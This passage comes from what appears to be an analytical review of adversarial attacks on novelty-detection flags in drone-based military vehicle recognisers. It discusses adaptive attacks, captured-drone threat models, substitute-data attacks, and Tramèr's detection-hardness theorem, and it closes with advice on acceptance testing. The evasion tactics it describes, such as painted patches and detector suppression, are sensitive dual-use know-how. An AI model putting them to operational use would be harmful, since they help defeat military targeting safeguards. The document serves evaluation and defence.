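| 1,000 queries to the classifier, ignoring the detector | 8/255 | 97.6% |

Detection drops from near-perfect to about 22% because the attacker is given access to the detector, and even 22% may be an overestimate. The attack used a weight to balance suppressing the detector against changing the label, and the largest weight tested did the most damage. With a threshold that allowed 50% false alarms, the attacker's failure rate fell from 74.8% to 73.0% and then 68.5% as the weight increased, so a larger weight might have done more damage. Yun and colleagues say that stronger attacks remain to be tried.

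They also found that the two goals usually conflicted, because changes that pushed the picture towards a wrong label tended to increase the reconstruction errors. This could make the disguised tank harder to hide than the air-defence vehicle, whose crew doesn't need to change the label.

*Multi-Layer Confidence Scoring for Detection of Out-of-Distribution Samples* (Capelli, de Souza Rosa and colleagues, 2025) proposes a single score for detecting unfamiliar pictures, attacked pictures and ordinary mistakes. The score is based on whether a network's inner layers follow the usual pattern for the predicted class. On two networks trained on CIFAR-100, it detected PGD attacks with an AUROC of 0.79 and 0.87, compared with 0.50 and 0.55 for softmax confidence. Softmax confidence reached 0.93 to 0.96 against two attacks that barely crossed the boundary between classes. This supports the earlier explanation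 that whether a label attack triggers the flag depends on where the attack stops.

Capelli and colleagues argue that methods which read the inner layers are more robust by design, but their four attacks all targeted the label, so the results don't support a claim about adaptive attackers. Carlini and Wagner had completely defeated a detector that read the inner layers once they included it in the attack.

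### What a real opponent would know

It is sensible for a test to assume that the enemy knows the system perfectly, but a real enemy may know less. The most direct way to learn more is to capture the equipment. A drone that lands intact may carry the network, the steps that prepare each picture and the threshold for the flag. If the enemy can read these, they can compute attacks on the actual score until the next update. Encryption might protect the weights, but engineers could still show pictures to a working drone and watch how it responds. A drone that sends its video to a distant server would reveal much less.

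The enemy could also start from a public model. Capelli and colleagues built their recognisers in a common way, by taking networks already trained on ImageNet, replacing the last layer and training them further on their own classes. A military supplier might do the same to save time and data. An enemy who guessed the starting model would then have a rough copy of many of the recogniser's features, though further training would have changed them by an unknown amount.

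Substitute data seem to be good enough for an attacker in small tests. Carlini and Wagner split the MNIST training digits in half, gave one half to the attacker and trained the defender's network on the other. Attacks built on the attacker's dropout network evaded the defender's 90% of the time. Increasing the average change to the images by 15% raised this to 98%. For the detector that compared features with training pictures, an attacker with 5% of the data did as well as one with full knowledge. But both halves of MNIST come from the same source. An enemy's photographs of the same vehicles would differ in camera, season and background, so these figures probably overstate how well a real substitute would work.

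*Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models* distinguishes several kinds of missing knowledge, but in data on wine rather than vehicles. A Bayesian neural network with one hidden layer of three units predicted the quality of white wines from 11 chemical measurements. The attacker altered one wine's measurements to raise its predicted value from about 1.4 to a target of 3, with the L2 norm of the changes limited to 0.5.

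The attack worked almost as well when the attacker didn't know the network's architecture. When the attacker had only a third of the training data, the attack missed its target by 0.73 on average, compared with a gap of about 1.6 before the attack. An attacker who knew only the seven most useful measurements missed by 0.43, and one who knew only the seven least useful missed by 1.36. The researchers call this last attack reasonably effective, but it closed only about 15% of the gap.

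In a second test, the attacker tried to change the whole predicted distribution by making it more spread out, so this wasn't a suppression attack. Only the attacker with the seven least useful measurements did much worse than one with full knowledge. Each result also comes from just four runs on a very small model. These numbers are therefore a poor basis for estimating what an enemy would lose by not knowing a vehicle recogniser's design, but they suggest that keeping the architecture secret may protect less than keeping the training data secret.

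An enemy learns least from observed behaviour. The query attack in Yun and colleagues' test needed 1,000 responses from the classifier and, without a detector, left only 5.5% of the pictures correctly labelled. A truck crew sees at most whether a drone attacked. If an army paints 20 trucks in each of two patterns and loses 12 of one and 5 of the other, it has some reason to prefer the second, but it can't tell whether the recogniser, an analyst or luck made the difference. An army could use battlefield results to help choose among a few patterns, but not to adjust thousands of pixels.

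### Detecting an attack is nearly as hard as resisting it

Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that a detector that works against every attack up to size ε can be used to build a classifier that correctly labels every picture attacked by up to ε/2. Flagging therefore has only a limited advantage over classifying, even though a flag only has to indicate that something is wrong.

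Suppose a recogniser correctly labels a clean picture of a tank, and for any change of up to 8/255 it either keeps that label or raises a flag. An attacker now changes the picture by 4/255. If the recogniser labels the attacked picture, the label must be right. If it raises a flag, the new classifier searches within 4/255 of the attacked picture for one that the recogniser accepts. The search will succeed because the original is in range. Any picture it finds is within 8/255 of the original, so the recogniser must label it a tank.

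This search would take far too long with a real network for anyone to use the classifier, but the theorem is useful for checking published claims. Tramèr argues that data, not computing power, seems to limit robust classifiers, so one that beat all the others would be a breakthrough even if it were impractically slow. He found that the results claimed for 12 of 14 detectors implied such a breakthrough, though none of their designers had claimed one. One had a reported robust accuracy of 75% on CIFAR-10 for L2 changes of up to 2.9, which implies a classifier with 75% accuracy for changes of up to 1.45, where the best known one had 30%. The results for the Mahalanobis-distance detector, which its designers offered for both unfamiliar and attacked pictures, implied a classifier with 81% accuracy where the best had 59%.

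A claim can pass the check and still be false. One of the two detectors with plausible numbers was among the thirteen defences that Tramèr and colleagues had already broken.

The same check can be applied to Yun and colleagues' result of 93% with an adversarially trained network. If that network labels 85% of clean pictures correctly, and 5% of clean pictures raise false alarms, the implied robust accuracy is at least

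0.85 × 0.933 − 0.05 = 0.74

Tramèr gives about 79% for the best classifier in 2021 at half the budget, so the 93% would start to look suspicious on these grounds only if the network's clean accuracy were above about 90%. The result could be real, but it still needs to be tested against a stronger attack.

The theorem doesn't rule out robust detection as a useful defence, because it allows a detector to withstand changes twice as large as a classifier can. Certified results fit this pattern closely. On CIFAR-10, a certified classifier reached 39% accuracy for changes of up to 4/255, and a certified detector reached 37% for changes of up to 8/255.

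The proof also assumes that the clean picture shows a known type and that the system accepts it and names it correctly. The tank disguised as a fuel truck fits these assumptions, but the system should flag the air-defence vehicle even without an attack. In that case, there may be no acceptable picture for the search to find, and the theorem doesn't limit how robust the flag could be.

The second assumption is that the size of a change behaves like a distance, so the change from A to C is never larger than the change from A to B plus the change from B to C. The size of a painted patch doesn't follow this rule. A crew might add a patch 10 pixels wide at the front of a truck and another at the back. The two changes add up to 20, but a single patch covering both would have to span the whole truck, which could be 60 pixels. Tramèr therefore leaves patches as an open problem.

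### When a novelty flag can be learned at all

*On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and Liu, 2024) examines whether training can produce a good novelty flag even without an attacker. It uses the "probably approximately correct" standard of learning, which requires that a method with enough training data very probably come close to the best rule available. The paper gives a condition that any learnable problem must meet, then proves that in several settings no method can meet this standard.

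Suppose, for example, that a recogniser is given pictures of 1,000 familiar vehicles and 100 unfamiliar ones, and that 50 of the familiar ones are troop carriers photographed from an awkward angle. If no unfamiliar vehicle looks like those 50 pictures, the system should accept such pictures, because flagging them would cause 50 false alarms. If 80 of the unfamiliar vehicles look like them, and a miss is as bad as a false alarm, the system should flag them all, because 50 false alarms are better than 80 misses. No method can determine which rule is better from the training data, because they contain only familiar vehicles and are identical in both cases.

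Fang and colleagues point out that some of the conditions behind their impossibility results may not hold in practice. In the example, the difficulty would disappear if the two groups never looked alike, which a sharper camera or a second sensor might achieve. Labelled pictures of likely enemy vehicles would also help, because engineers could use them to tell which case they face.

Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) are more optimistic in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*. They distinguish uniform learnability, which roughly means that a fixed amount of data is enough for every case under consideration, from non-uniform learnability, where harder cases may need more. Several of the negative results become positive under the weaker, non-uniform requirement. This offers an operator limited reassurance, because someone who has never seen the enemy's new vehicle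 can't know whether it is one of the cases that need more data.

Neither theory settles what happens under attack. A suppression attack makes unfamiliar pictures look familiar to the network, which might turn a case where the flag can be learned into one where it can't. But an impossibility theorem about all possible unfamiliar objects doesn't rule out a flag that catches most of the vehicles an army actually meets.

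### Why an average miss rate misleads

Suppose a flag misses 10% of ordinary unfamiliar vehicles and 98% of attacked ones, and that one unfamiliar vehicle in ten is attacked. The overall miss rate is

0.9 × 0.10 + 0.1 × 0.98 = 0.188

or 18.8%. This is arithmetic with invented rates, not a forecast. An official who sees only the total might reasonably accept the system, although it almost never catches an attacked vehicle.

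The average miss rate can also fall without any progress against attacks. If engineers halve the miss rate for ordinary vehicles to 5%, the average falls to 14.3%, but the flag still misses 98% of attacked vehicles. The enemy also chooses what share of vehicles use the attack. Once crews learn that it works, half of the unfamiliar vehicles might use it, which would put the original flag's average miss rate at 54%.

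Averages over vehicle types have the same weakness even without an attack. Suppose a flag catches 99% of each of nine unfamiliar types and 10% of a tenth. Its average is about 90%, but an enemy who learns this can send only the tenth type. A test report should therefore list results separately for each type and each attack, and give more attention to the worst result than to the mean.

### What an acceptance test should report

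Carlini and Wagner's advice to researchers is a good starting point for an army buying a recogniser. They recommend testing with strong attacks designed with knowledge of the defence, using more than one dataset, and reporting detections and false alarms separately, including the detection rate at 1% false alarms. They also ask researchers to publish their code, because seven of the ten detectors they tested came without any. A supplier is unlikely to publish a military recogniser, but could give an independent team full access to it.

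The main result should be a curve of the miss rate against the attack budget, at the threshold that operators will use. For digital attacks, the budget can be a norm. For physical attacks, it should describe what a crew can do, such as how much of the vehicle it may cover, which paints it has or how many reflectors it can carry. The curve also helps to reveal a faulty attack. An attacker with an unlimited digital budget can replace the whole picture with one of a familiar troop carrier that the recogniser accepts, so if the flag still catches every attack at that budget, the attack is not working properly.

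The attack has to target the score as deployed, including every step that leads to it. Engineers may compress a network to fit on a drone, or average ten dropout passes in the field instead of the 30 used in the laboratory. Either change could alter the gradients and the threshold. The testers should report which attacks they tried, including the ones that failed, and how long they spent, since surviving two days of one person's work is weaker evidence of robustness than surviving two months.

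Some vehicle types must be kept out of all training data, including the outliers used to teach the flag what "unfamiliar" looks like. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) notes that detectors trained on labelled unfamiliar examples tend to do better than others but need data with good coverage. In Capelli and colleagues' comparison, a Mahalanobis detector on one network was trained with photographs of places as its unfamiliar examples, and it recognised other photographs of places as unfamiliar with an AUROC of 0.99. When its unfamiliar examples were house numbers, the score for places fell to 0.03, which means it nearly always ranked the places as more familiar than the familiar pictures. On their other network, the score was 0.99 both times. A supplier who tested only with the training outliers would have missed the failure.

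If testers photograph 30 disguised vehicles in a physical trial and the flag catches all of them, the true miss rate could still be as high as 9.5% (the upper limit at 95% confidence). Showing that it is below 1% would take 299 independent attempts without a miss, and 299 frames of the same truck from one flight would not count as independent. Few armies could run that many trials for every disguise, so most of the testing will probably have to be done in simulation, with field trials to check the simulation's predictions.

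Every update should be followed by a new test. Yun and colleagues aimed for a 5% false alarm rate and set the threshold with conformal prediction's ranking rule, which works only if future pictures resemble the calibration pictures. When they switched to a very different kind of clean picture, the old threshold could cause too many false alarms. Resetting it with new pictures brought the rate back to between 4.5% and 5.4%.

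Resetting the threshold takes little time, but it doesn't test whether the network resists attacks. The old attack images were built for the old weights, so a new network may flag them and still be just as easy to fool. Someone has to build new attacks, and if Tramèr and colleagues are right that this work can't be automated, a supplier that updates its recogniser every month to keep up with new paint schemes will also need a team of attackers every month.
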